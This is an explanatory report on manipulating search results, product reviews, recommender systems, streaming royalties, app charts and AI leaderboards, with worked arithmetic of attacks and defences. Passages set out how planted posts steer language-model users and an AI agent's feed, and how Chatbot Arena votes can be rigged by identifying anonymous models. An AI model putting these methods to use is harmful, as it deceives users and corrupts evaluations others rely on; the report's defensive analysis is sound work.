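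The new wording closes a loophole, since text can shape an AI answer without ranking first. But Google's detailed rules still define link spam, cloaking (showing a search engine different content from what visitors see) and scaled content abuse by the aim of manipulating search rankings. A planted comment with no link fits none of these rules well and falls only under the general definition.

The penalties are also poorly suited to text planted on other people's sites. Google can demote a company's site for its self-promotional lists. But if the planted text is one comment in a Reddit thread, demoting the thread punishes everyone else who wrote there, and the person who planted the comment may have no site to demote. The policy also covers only Google's own products, although other chatbots face the same manipulation.

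In April 2026 Google also said that it may now take manual action based on spam reports from the public. This could help it deal faster with spam that its software misses. It also gives companies a reason to file false reports against their rivals, so the policy's value depends heavily on how carefully Google's reviewers check the reports.

### Is search getting worse, or do corrections keep up?

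Google releases a spam update when it makes a notable improvement to its automatic detection. The dates and durations in the table come from Search Engine Roundtable, Google's status dashboard and, for September, Rijo (2026), *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*.

| Spam update | Time to roll out | Days since the previous one began |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 27 days | 250 |
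| March 2026 | 19.5 hours | 210 |
| June 2026 | 2 days, 1 hour | 92 |
| August 2026 | 2 days, 16 hours | 55 |
| September 2026 | 13 days, 16 hours | 37 |

The gaps between updates have clearly become shorter. Google may be correcting manipulation faster, or there may be more of it to correct, but the dates alone don't show which. Google seldom says what an update targets. Search Engine Journal noted that Google published no explanation of the August update and announced no new types of violation.

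Ray predicted in October that a major ranking update was close. Schwartz (2026), in *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out*, reported that one finished on 24 November after 14 days. This is a weak test of Ray's reasoning, because Google had already released broad updates in March and May, and another was likely before the end of the year anyway.

The time it takes to roll out an update is also a poor measure of how long manipulation lasts. The Google bombs worked for years. By Ray's account, self-promotional lists worked for a year or two before any site visibly suffered. Even if a correction takes only three days to roll out, it may come long after the manipulators have made their money.

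Finding out whether search quality is falling requires repeating the same searches over a long period. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) followed 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of those in the search results did. Pages with more of these links tended to have simpler text. Spam sites repeatedly dropped out of the results after updates, then came back or gave way to new ones. By the end of the year, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start, but text quality had declined on all three engines.

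So the title's question got a mixed answer, even for the kind of search where manipulation is most profitable. Google told Fortune that the study looked only at product reviews and didn't reflect search as a whole. That objection fairly limits the conclusion, although people about to spend money have particular reason to care about these searches. The data also end in 2023, before Google's rules on mass-produced pages and before AI answers became common. Google said in April 2024 that its changes that spring had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, but outsiders can't check that figure without knowing how the company measured it.

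Google warns that when a site fixes its violations, its ranking may improve only after Google's systems have learned "over a period of months" that the site complies. The site cannot regain any ranking that came from spam links. The delay and the permanent loss make manipulation less attractive, but a site that Google has demoted by mistake may face a similar wait.

Anyone who runs a search engine or an AI answer service can measure how long manipulation works. They can choose a few hundred questions where manipulation would be worthwhile to the manipulator, ask them every week, and save the answers along with the pages behind them. When a manipulated page turns up, the saved copies show when it first appeared, and later copies show when it disappeared. The trend in the time between those dates over several years is a better measure of the defence than the number of updates.

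## Recognising manipulation of ratings, reviews and recommendations

Shops, review sites and streaming services judge quality by asking people what they think or by counting what people do. To manipulate the result, someone has to fake these opinions or actions. The fakes often arrive in a burst, come from the same few people, or disagree with what later customers report.

### The arithmetic of an average rating

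Suppose a product has 20 reviews averaging 3.5 stars, or 70 stars in total. Buying ten five-star reviews would bring the total to 120 stars over 30 reviews, an average of 4.0. The same ten reviews would raise the average of a product with 2,000 reviews from 3.5 to only 3.51.

A site can protect products with few reviews by smoothing, which means adding notional reviews before it calculates the average:

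displayed rating = (*S* + *m* · *p*) / (*n* + *m*)

Here *S* is the total number of stars, *n* is the number of real reviews, *m* is the number of notional ones, and *p* is the rating the site gives them, usually the average for similar products. With 50 notional reviews at 3.8, the product starts at 3.71, and the ten bought reviews raise it only to 3.88. The seller can still reach any rating below five stars by buying more reviews, but each further increase costs more.

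| Displayed rating the seller wants | Five-star reviews needed, plain average | Five-star reviews needed, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 20 |
| 4.25 | 20 | 50 |
| 4.5 | 40 | 110 |

This protection puts good new products at a disadvantage. If a newcomer's customers give it 4.8 stars on average, its displayed rating is only 3.97 after ten reviews. It needs 34 reviews to overtake an established rival with a displayed rating of 4.2, and 117 to reach 4.5. A poor newcomer with ten reviews averaging 3.0 still gets a displayed rating of 3.67. Smoothing makes bought reviews less effective, but it also gives good newcomers a stronger reason to buy them.

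False bad reviews can lower a product's rating more than false good ones can raise it. One extra review changes a plain average by (*r* − average) / (*n* + 1), where *r* is the new rating and *n* is the number of existing reviews. For a product with 20 reviews averaging 4.5, a five-star review adds 0.02 and a one-star review subtracts 0.17, seven times as much. Ten one-star reviews would lower the plain average to 3.33, or the rating on the smoothed scale from 4.0 to 3.63.

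The median protected the traffic detector in ANTIDOTE, but it is less useful for product ratings. Any product with more than half its ratings at five stars has a median of five, so a site that used medians could not separate excellent products from decent ones.

### Suspicious reviews on Yelp

Researchers seldom know which reviews are fake. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) used restaurant reviews that Yelp's filter had marked as suspicious, about 16% of the total, as a proxy for fake ones. These reviews gave more extreme ratings than the rest, both high and low. They were more common for independent restaurants than for chains, and for restaurants with low ratings or many close competitors.

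That pattern fits the incentives, since a chain's customers already know what to expect and depend less on Yelp. But it could partly reflect how the filter works. If the filter is more likely to flag reviews from new accounts, and independent restaurants attract more first-time reviewers, those restaurants will seem to cheat more even if they don't. Luca and Zervas therefore also examined businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting soliciting fake reviews, and the results supported their main findings.

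### The market for fake Amazon reviews

In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) directly observed Amazon sellers buying fake reviews. Their research assistants joined private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers, and recorded about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. The researchers then tracked those products' ratings, sales ranks and positions in Amazon's search results.

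On an average day in 2020, they found about 23 such groups with some 16,000 members each, although many people probably belonged to several. A typical group had 568 requests for reviews a day. The reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review and then got a refund through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24.

Amazon labelled the review a "Verified Purchase" because the reviewer had bought the product. Sellers also recruited people with a history of reviews and asked for long texts with photos. A shop that trusts reviews with these features will trust many bought reviews.

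Most of the sellers sought fake reviews for products that were already established. Only 94 of the 1,500 products were in their first month on Amazon, and the typical product had been there for about five months and had 45 reviews. Its average rating was slightly higher than its competitors'. This seems to contradict the Yelp finding about low ratings, but earlier campaigns may already have raised these products' ratings. Sales also tended to fall in the weeks before a campaign, which could have worried even sellers with good ratings.

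After sellers started buying reviews, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. The average rating of each week's reviews rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 and returned to its old level within two to four weeks. Sales increased from around 16 to 20 units a week, including the units that the paid reviewers bought. The products also rose in Amazon's search results, and two months after the campaign ended they had lost little of that gain.

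A campaign might coincide with advertising or a price cut, so these changes alone don't show that the reviews increased sales. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Sellers who had bought reviews just before this period behaved like other sellers who bought reviews, but their products didn't get the usual boost in ratings. The products whose ratings did rise sold significantly better, which is good evidence that the reviews increased sales.

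The most revealing sign came after sellers stopped buying reviews, when the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70% in relative terms (for example, from 10% to 17%). Among products listed for less than 60 days, over 20% of ratings were one-star two months later. Some of these customers may have been reacting more to an inflated rating than to a bad product, but either way they got less than the reviews had led them to expect. A rise in the rating followed by many disappointed customers is stronger evidence of manipulation than the rise alone, though it comes late.

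Amazon found many of the fakes, eventually deleting about 43% of the reviews on these products, compared with 23% on competing products whose sellers the researchers hadn't seen buying reviews. The 23% figure is high, which could mean that Amazon also deleted many honest reviews or that some competitors bought fake ones elsewhere. Half of the deleted reviews had been up for more than 53 days, while the typical campaign lasted six days, so most sellers had already benefited by the time Amazon removed the reviews.

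### Shared reviewers and first-time reviewers

Sellers who buy reviews from the same groups end up with the same reviewers. A researcher who studied this market told Nautilus that these sellers depend on a relatively small number of people, and that unusual clusters in the network of products and reviewers reveal the sellers with high accuracy.

Suppose a shop has 100,000 reviewers, and two unrelated products have 50 reviews each. If reviewers choose products at random, the two products should share 50 × 50 / 100,000 = 0.025 reviewers on average, which means they will nearly always share none. If both sellers recruit their reviewers from the same pool of 500 people, the products should share about five. But real customers don't choose at random. Aquarium owners, for example, will review many of the same pumps and filters. Overlap should therefore be compared among products of the same kind,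 and the strongest evidence of manipulation is overlap between products that few people would buy together.

A seller can avoid this overlap by using new accounts, but then the product has an unusual number of reviewers with no history. The British consumer organisation Which? found a business on the review site Trustpilot with a score of 4.9 from 974 reviews, although Trustpilot had posted a warning about the business's misleading behaviour. Accounts that had reviewed no other business had left 91% of its five-star ratings.

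That share means little without a comparison, because a firm that emails every customer asking for a review will also attract many first-time reviewers. But an honest firm's first-time reviewers should include some unhappy ones. If almost every five-star rating comes from a new account while established reviewers are much less enthusiastic, the site has good reason to investigate.

### Reviews that a language model wrote

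Readers and moderators have long looked for odd wording to spot fake reviews, but this is now a poor guide. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave 300 people in the United Kingdom 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were real Amazon reviews, and OpenAI's o1 model had written the rest. The participants classified 50.8% correctly, about the same as guessing at random.

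Language models did no better than people at the same task, but they made different mistakes. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and tended to believe fake negative ones. The models tended to accept reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length. A shop that lets either people or models make the final decision will have particular trouble catching machine-written negative reviews meant to harm a rival.

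The test used only 25 reviews of each kind, all from one product category. The fake reviews averaged 66 words and the real ones 36. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but such a small sample can easily miss a difference that exists. "Real" meant only that a person had written the review, and some of those people may have been paid. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 British government study, which estimated that at least one in ten reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake.

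The larger limitation is that the participants saw only the review's text and rating. A platform can also check when the account was created, what it bought, what else it reviewed and who else posted that day. An AI model can easily vary the wording of a thousand reviews, but that doesn't make the accounts posting them look independent. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need trustworthy proof of purchase. The Amazon study shows that an ordinary purchase isn't enough, because the seller can refund the buyer outside the platform.

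Platforms now remove millions of fake reviews a year. Samantaray (2026) reported in *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* that Google blocked or removed more than 292 million policy-violating reviews in 2025, while publishing over 1 billion. Google also restricted more than 782,000 accounts and removed over 13 million fake business profiles. According to TechInformed, Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, 90% of them automatically.

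These totals don't measure how well the platforms catch fake reviews. As with Google's spam updates, a rise could mean better detection or more manipulation, and neither company can count the fakes it missed. Google's total may also include reviews from genuine customers, since those can also violate its policies. A platform would learn more by buying reviews for its own test product and measuring how many get through and how long they stay up.

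### One-star campaigns and extortion

The effect of a one-star campaign, such as the one against the CNN app in 2017, depends heavily on the period the rating covers. Bursztein gave no figure for that campaign's effect, so the numbers here are invented. If an app has 100,000 ratings averaging 4.0, 5,000 one-star ratings lower its all-time average to 3.86. But if the store uses only the past week's ratings, and 2,000 honest users gave the app an average of 4.0 that week, the same campaign lowers the average to 1.86. Counting only recent ratings helps a developer who has fixed a bad app recover quickly, but it also lets a short campaign lower the rating quickly.

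A coordinated rating campaign is usually easy to see, because it produces a burst of ratings at one end of the scale. Deciding whether the burst is false is harder, because an update that makes an app crash will also bring thousands of one-star ratings in a day. If a crash is the cause, crash reports should go up at the same time, and the complaints should come from people who had been using the app. In a campaign, many of the accounts may have installed the app only to rate it, and the burst may follow a call to action on a message board.

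Bursztein advises platforms not to impose penalties automatically based on user feedback alone. They should first check whether the feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence. In CNN's case, a store that automatically hid any app whose rating collapsed would have helped the attackers by hiding CNN's app.

Samantaray described scammers who flood a business with fake one-star reviews and then demand payment to remove them. When Google Maps detects a sudden spike in spam reviews, it removes the fake ones, pauses new reviews, alerts the owner and displays a notice that tells customers why. This removes most of the scammer's leverage. But an attacker could also trigger a pause to stop a new restaurant from collecting good reviews in its opening weeks, so pauses need to be short and the platform should watch for businesses whose reviews are paused repeatedly.

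### Invented profiles in recommenders

A recommender system suggests films, products or posts to each user. One common kind finds people whose past ratings resemble the user's and predicts that the user will like what they liked. In 2004 Lam and Riedl explored how someone could manipulate such a system by creating fake users, a practice known as shilling. They experimented on a large set of film ratings and concluded that operators needed new ways to evaluate and detect these attacks.

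The example below has three honest users and one fake one. The system must predict how Anna would rate film X, which she hasn't seen.

| User | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film X | Similarity to Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? | |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cara | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Invented profile | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1.0 |

The similarity is the correlation between two users' ratings of films A, B and C. It is 1 if the ratings rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they are unrelated. The prediction is an average of the neighbours' ratings of film X, weighted by similarity:

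prediction = Σ (similarity · rating) / Σ similarity

With Ben and Cara alone, Anna's predicted rating for the film is (0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 2) / 1 = 2.0. The invented profile raises it to (0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 2 + 1.0 · 5) / 2 = 3.5. With one fake user among the four, the system might now recommend a film that Anna would probably dislike.

The attacker didn't need to know anything about Anna to invent this profile. It gives films A, B and C their average ratings among the honest users (4, 3 and 2), and many sites display such averages. A profile made of averages agrees fairly well with almost everyone, so it becomes a neighbour to many people. Here it also has a similarity of 0.5 to both Ben and Cara.

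More honest neighbours would dilute the attack. If 20 people with a similarity of 0.5 had given film X two stars, one invented profile would raise Anna's prediction only to 2.27, and the attacker would need ten to reach 3.5. The easiest target is a film that few people have rated, just as rare words are the easiest target in a spam filter. But a large user base doesn't always help, because many systems use only the closest neighbours. If the system uses the 20 most similar users, 20 invented profiles with a similarity of 1.0 can fill every place, and the honest opinions no longer count.

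These invented profiles can be recognised because they are too typical. Real people have a few unusual tastes, so their ratings scatter around the averages, while invented profiles stay close to the averages on everything except the film they promote. They also resemble one another more than any group of real users would, and all give the same obscure film an extreme rating. An attacker can add random variation to hide this, but that makes the profiles less similar to real users and therefore less influential.

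### The Like Trap

A recommender can also be manipulated through the posts it recommends, without any fake users. Xing, He and Li tested this in *The Like Trap* (September 2026) on simulated social media users, each a language model with a written profile. The attacker knew the user's public biography and published all the posts at the start. The posts were divided into five stages, each slightly less similar to the biography than the last.

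The recommender gave each post a score for each user:

score = *s* · (1 + *w* · *L*)

Here *s* is the post's similarity to the user's profile, and *L* is its average similarity to the last five posts the user liked. Both are at most 1. The weight *w* is normally 1, so a post that closely resembles recent likes can get almost double its basic score. In each round the system took the 100 highest-scoring posts and showed the user ten of them, chosen at random.

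In the paper's example, the hundredth most similar ordinary post has an *s* of 0.80, and the five stages have values of 0.87, 0.82, 0.78, 0.73 and 0.68. Only the first two stages reach the top 100 through similarity alone, and the later ones depend on likes. Suppose the user has just liked five stage-four posts, and a stage-five post has a similarity of 0.95 to them. The stage-five post scores 0.68 · 1.95 = 1.33. An ordinary post at the top-100 boundary resembles those likes much less, with an *L* of about 0.58 under the paper's assumptions, so it scores 0.80 · 1.58 = 1.27. The stage-five post therefore ranks higher, although it matches the profile less well.

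The attacker can lead the user some distance away from the profile, but not to an arbitrary subject. Once all five recent likes come from the same stage, further posts from that stage score at most about 2*s*, while the ordinary post scores 0.80 · (1 + 0.80*s*). The two scores are equal when *s* is about 0.59, and below that the ordinary post ranks higher again.

Xing and colleagues ran the attack on 50 user profiles with six language models. They used about 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones, 40 per stage. The stages appeared in the expected order. Depending on the model, posts from the final stage first filled half of the feed between rounds 179 and 248 of 400. Between 48 and 69 of the 200 planted posts entered the top 100 although their similarity alone was too low to place them there, and the users liked 32 to 57 of those.

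"Half of the feed" refers to the first round in which five of the ten posts came from the final stage, not to a lasting share, so it sounds more dramatic than it is. The final stage had only 40 posts and the pool held 100, so a feed could contain at most four of them on average, and reaching five always took some luck. If 20 of the 100 posts in the pool came from the final stage, five or more of them would appear in about one round in 40.

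The simulation also made some drift inevitable. A post left the pool once the user liked it, and no new ordinary posts arrived, so users ran out of the posts that suited them best. A run without planted posts would show how much of the drift came from this. Later stages appeared sooner when the researchers increased the weight *w*, which is some evidence that likes contributed too.

The gradual approach mattered less than the paper's title suggests. With the final stage alone, planted posts reached 40 of the 50 users. Xing and colleagues explain that some ordinary posts resembled the planted ones closely enough for likes on them to have the same effect. Adding earlier stages raised the number to all 50.

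### What simulated users can show

Simulated users are good for studying the ranking formula. The researchers could repeat the same 400 rounds with a different weight or a longer memory of likes, which no platform could do with the same real people. The formula also raises the score of similar posts in the same way whether a like comes from a simulated user or a real one.

The number of rounds in the simulation is a poor guide to how quickly people would follow such a trail, and it can't be converted into days. The models liked roughly 4% to 30% of the posts they saw, depending on the model and the type of post, and nobody knows whether people with the same profiles would do the same. People get bored with repetition, follow friends, and close the app. When Xing and colleagues told the models to prefer novelty, the attack became slower and much less effective. The simulation also left out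 other users and the age and popularity of posts, all of which affect a real feed.

The simulation is, however, close to reality for people who let an AI agent manage their social media accounts, because the agent, like the simulated users, is a language model with a profile. Xing and colleagues repeated the test with OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can already use this way, and planted posts again took up a large share of the feed. However, the agent could only like a post, refresh or do nothing, and it started each round with no memory of the previous one.

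On a real platform, the planted posts should be recognisable as a group. They share names, hashtags and much of their wording, because each stage is a light revision of the one before, and they appear at about the same time. A platform can also compare each user's feed with one it builds from the profile alone. If the two feeds grow steadily more different and a few sources account for most of the difference, likes may be steering the feed for someone else's benefit. A user who has taken up a new hobby, by contrast, will usually like posts from many unrelated sources.

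### Billions of plays that nobody heard

Streaming services pay musicians according to how often people play their songs. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected more than $8 million in royalties by using automated accounts to play AI-generated songs. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) announced his sentence on 6 October.

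The Record reported that Smith bought email addresses in bulk, paid people to register accounts, and ran as many as 10,000 accounts at once. Streaming services would notice an unknown song with millions of plays. According to The Washington Times (2026), prosecutors said Smith therefore used AI to create hundreds of thousands of tracks and spread the plays among them. So he wanted a huge number of slightly popular songs rather than a chart-topping one, which would have made listeners and rivals look at him closely.

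Such a scheme is easier to detect from plays per account than from plays per track. Wieduwilt's *Musician pleads guilty to $8M AI streaming fraud* gives figures of 1,040 accounts and 661,440 plays a day. Spread over, say, 200,000 tracks, that is about three plays per track per day, which would look normal. But it is also 636 plays per account per day, or one every 2 minutes and 16 seconds around the clock. At three minutes a song, 636 songs would take almost 32 hours.

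A fraudster could respond by using more accounts with fewer plays each. With 10,000 accounts, 66 plays a day each would have produced the same total, and an enthusiastic listener could play that many. A service would then have to look at what the accounts play. Real listeners share tastes with many other people and play some well-known songs, while these accounts would share a catalogue that hardly anyone else had heard of.

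Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) recounts that a music distributor, a company that delivers songs to streaming services, flagged Smith's plays as abuse in March 2018 and threatened that October to withdraw his releases. Smith called the warning "absolutely wrong and crazy", and the payments continued for years. Wieduwilt credits the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which handles songwriters' royalties in the United States, with flagging the fraud in early 2023. The case is therefore as much a failure to act on a warning as a failure to detect fraud. It would have helped if the distributor's suspicion had led the services to examine the accounts behind the plays, because Smith's denial would have carried little weight in such a check.

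Smith's case is unusually large but not unique. Music Business Worldwide reported that in March 2024 a Danish court sentenced a man to 18 months in prison for data fraud and copyright infringement after he used bots to inflate the plays of 689 tracks.

### Taking over an app-store chart

App developers can also buy popularity, for example through fake downloads, which He and colleagues mention as a way to gain visibility in search rankings. In July 2010, Apple removed a developer from its App Store after his book apps had taken about 40 of the top 50 places in the store's book chart. Apple cited fraudulent purchases and said about 400 of its 150 million iTunes customers were affected.

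A few hundred accounts can be enough to manipulate a category chart because it compares apps only with others in that category. If the fiftieth book app sells nine copies in a day, 400 accounts that buy one copy each can give 40 apps ten sales apiece and lift them above it. The same 400 purchases would make no difference to the chart for the whole store.

In this case the manipulation was hard to miss, since one little-known developer suddenly held most of a chart and customers complained about purchases they hadn't made. A developer who promotes a single app will attract less attention, but the store can still check what happened after the downloads. People who choose an app open it, and some rate it, keep it or ask for their money back. If an app climbs 100 places in a day and hardly anyone opens it the following week, the downloads probably came from people who never wanted it.

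## Judging leaderboards that AI developers compete on

AI developers compete for places on public leaderboards, much as app developers do in an app store's charts. The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena.

A visitor to the site types a prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four possible votes: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

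Outsiders can game the ranking by casting false votes, and developers can game it even when every vote is honest, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score.

### How votes become scores

Counting wins would be unfair to models that happen to face strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a score. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

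*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Here *D* is A's score minus B's. A 20-point lead means A should win 53% of the time, and a 100-point lead means 64%.

Arena originally updated two models' scores after each vote, much as chess federations update players' ratings after games. Suppose the scores are 1,300 and 1,200 and the step size is 4. The weaker model has a 36% chance of winning. If it wins, it gains 4 · (1 − 0.36) = 2.56 points and the stronger model loses the same amount. If the stronger model wins, it gains only 1.44 points and the weaker model loses 1.44.

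Arena later switched to fitting all votes together, as Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. Software now searches for the set of scores that makes the whole voting record most probable. If model A has won 600 battles against model B and lost 400, the best-fitting gap between their scores is 400 · log₁₀(600/400) = 70 points. If B wins the next 50 battles, the gap falls to 400 · log₁₀(600/450) = 50 points. A tie counts as half a win for each model.

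### Why developers care

Khosravi and Huo (2026) point out in *Certified Corruption Budgets* that leaderboards influence which AI models people trust, buy and build on. Besides publicity, developers get prompts and votes from Arena that are useful for training.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). It sells detailed evaluations to AI developers, so companies whose models it ranks can also be its customers. That doesn't show that the rankings are biased, but it is a good reason to want rules that outsiders can check.

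### Rigging the votes

An attacker who wants to promote a model first has to recognise its anonymous answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that simple software could identify a model from its wording, with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models they tested. In their simulation, an attacker who voted only when the target model appeared needed 3,127 false votes to move the fifth-ranked model to first place, and 381 to move the 129th-ranked model up four places.

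The attacker has to go through far more battles than that, because the site chooses the models and rarely picks the target. The same two attacks needed about 206,000 and 24,000 battles.

Min and colleagues also found a way to use the other battles. The Bradley–Terry fit links all the scores, so a vote between two models can change the ranking of a third. In the example below, an attacker wants to lift model T above its rival R. T has been compared only with model X, and R only with model Z.

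| Battles | Before | After 50 false votes for X over Z |
|---|---|---|
| T against X | 540 wins to 460, so T is 28 points above X | No change |
| R against Z | 550 wins to 450, so R is 35 points above Z | No change |
| X against Z | 500 wins each, so they are level | 550 wins to 500, so X is 17 points above Z |
| T against R | Never met; R is 7 points ahead | Never met; T is 10 points ahead |

The false votes made X look stronger, so T's wins over X counted for more. On the real leaderboard, most models have met many others, so any one pair has less effect, but an attacker can accumulate small effects over many battles.

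Min and colleagues simulated this attack on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. With 20,000 false votes, the attacker raised the target model by about ten places when voting in every battle, and by about four when voting only in battles that included it. The target rose five or six places even when it appeared in none of the new battles. In these tests, the attacker always knew which models were answering. In a smaller simulation where the attacker couldn't always identify them, the average gain was three to five places.

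Hundreds of votes are enough to improve a ranking, as the paper's abstract says, but only for small moves. The ten-place gains took thousands of votes, and the targets started around 92nd place. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that moving low-ranked models took only about 30% as many votes as moving high-ranked ones, partly because the low-ranked models had fewer honest votes to outweigh.

Both teams rigged votes only in simulations, although Min and colleagues collected some answers from the live site to check that their software could identify the models. Arena had bot protection, and its developers said in the January 2025 paper that they knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking.

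### What defences cost an attacker

Huang, Nasr and colleagues add up the attacker's costs like this:

cost = accounts · price per account + battles · price per battle + cost of the identification software

The software's estimated cost is $440, which would be almost the whole cost of an attack on a site with no defences. If the site limits each account to 100 battles and an account costs 15 cents, as in the RIPE 64 slides, the attack on first place would need 2,060 accounts and cost about $750 in total. A login requirement alone is therefore a weak defence if accounts are cheap.

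The researchers expected a much larger effect from refusing to count repeated prompts. They estimated that each new prompt would cost the attacker $2.20, or more than $450,000 for 206,000 battles. But Min and colleagues' software still worked on prompts it hadn't been trained on, so the cost could be far lower. A developer promoting its own model may not need such software, since it can look for the answer in its own logs.

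Min and colleagues tested three ways to detect or remove false votes:

- Suspending users who repeat the same choice cut the gain by 80% when the attacker always abstained from battles without the target. An attacker can avoid this by varying the choices.
- Comparing each user's votes with normal voting caught several strategies. When the attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, however, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain.
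- Discarding upsets, where a model won despite having less than a 30% chance, reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven. It also throws away honest votes.

An attacker can look normal by following the published ranking whenever the target model is absent. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that attackers who copy them can be detected. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

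Khosravi and Huo propose publishing, next to each claim that one model beats another, how many forged votes the claim can withstand. Suppose a model has won 6,000 of 10,000 battles against a rival. If the two were equal, someone would have had to forge about 2,000 of those wins, since the other 8,000 battles would have split evenly. Their method also allows for chance and for attackers who watch the published numbers. On real Arena votes, claims about clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. When making claims about all pairs at once, the researchers couldn't certify that GPT-4o was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with no forged votes.

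### When two votes decide first place

Close rankings can be fragile even without an attack. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two swapped the first and second models, both versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

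In both decisive votes, the second-placed model had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. The voters might have been careless, or the weaker model might have given a better answer. Min and colleagues' upset filter would probably have removed both votes, which would have changed the winner.

This is a worst case, because the researchers picked the most influential votes. Deleting two votes at random would almost never change the winner. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, and that the leaderboard gave no good reason to prefer the first. The winner was much harder to change on MT-bench, a smaller test with 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, where doing so required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes.

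### The best of 27 versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many anonymous versions of a model on Arena and published only the score of the one they released. In battles collected between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

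Picking the highest score overstates a model's quality even if every vote is honest. Each score contains some random error, and the version with the highest score has usually been lucky. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be 20 points (2.0 standard errors) above the true value.

More votes reduce the standard error of a model's rating, which is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes if its opponents are equally strong and there are no ties.

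| Versions tested | Average overstatement with 1,200 votes each | Average overstatement with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

A 20-point gap in score reflects a small difference in quality, but it can move a model several places on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

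### Do fresh votes remove the bias?

New votes after release don't share the earlier luck, so they pull the score back towards its true value. If a version looks 20 points too good after 1,200 votes and then receives *m* fresh ones, the remaining error averages about

20 · 1,200 / (1,200 + *m*)

The remaining bias is 7.5 points after 2,000 fresh votes and 2 points after 10,800. If the site counted only fresh votes, the bias would disappear at once, but the score would be less precise at first. Fresh votes therefore solve this part of the problem, but they arrive too late for the launch announcement, when the score gets the most attention.

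Fresh votes don't remove real differences between versions. Suppose the 27 versions also differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The winner will then look about 28 points better than the average version, and fresh votes will remove only the 14 points due to luck. The other 14 reflect voters' real preferences.

Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says the remaining advantage is "not a problem", because a benchmark should help developers choose their best model. That is reasonable if all developers have the same opportunity and voters prefer the most useful models. Singh and colleagues doubt that developers have the same opportunity, and Llama 4 gives reason to doubt that voters prefer the most useful models.

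### The platform's reply

LMArena answered the criticisms one by one in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Some of the disagreement concerns "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, as opposed to fully open-source models, whose developers also publish more of what went into making them.

| Singh and colleagues' claim | LMArena's reply | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|
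| Private testing could add about 100 points, according to a simulation | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores; its own found about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero with fresh votes | Little about luck: the simple estimate above gives 14 points, close to LMArena's figure. The revised paper itself gives both 100 points for 10 versions and 50 for 20. The value of real differences between versions is still in dispute |
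| Identical copies can get noticeably different scores | The error ranges overlap, so the gap is ordinary chance | Nothing statistical. The gap is ordinary chance, and developers can benefit from chance by choosing the higher score |
| An unstated policy favoured a few companies | The policy had been public since March 2024; any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and Cohere had tested nine models | Whether everyone knew. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic labs, and LMArena promised to make the permission explicit |
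| Open models received only 8.8% of the data | The figure was 40.9% with open-weight models included | Very little. The revised paper gives 8.9% for open-source and 29.7% for open-weight models, or 38.6% together |
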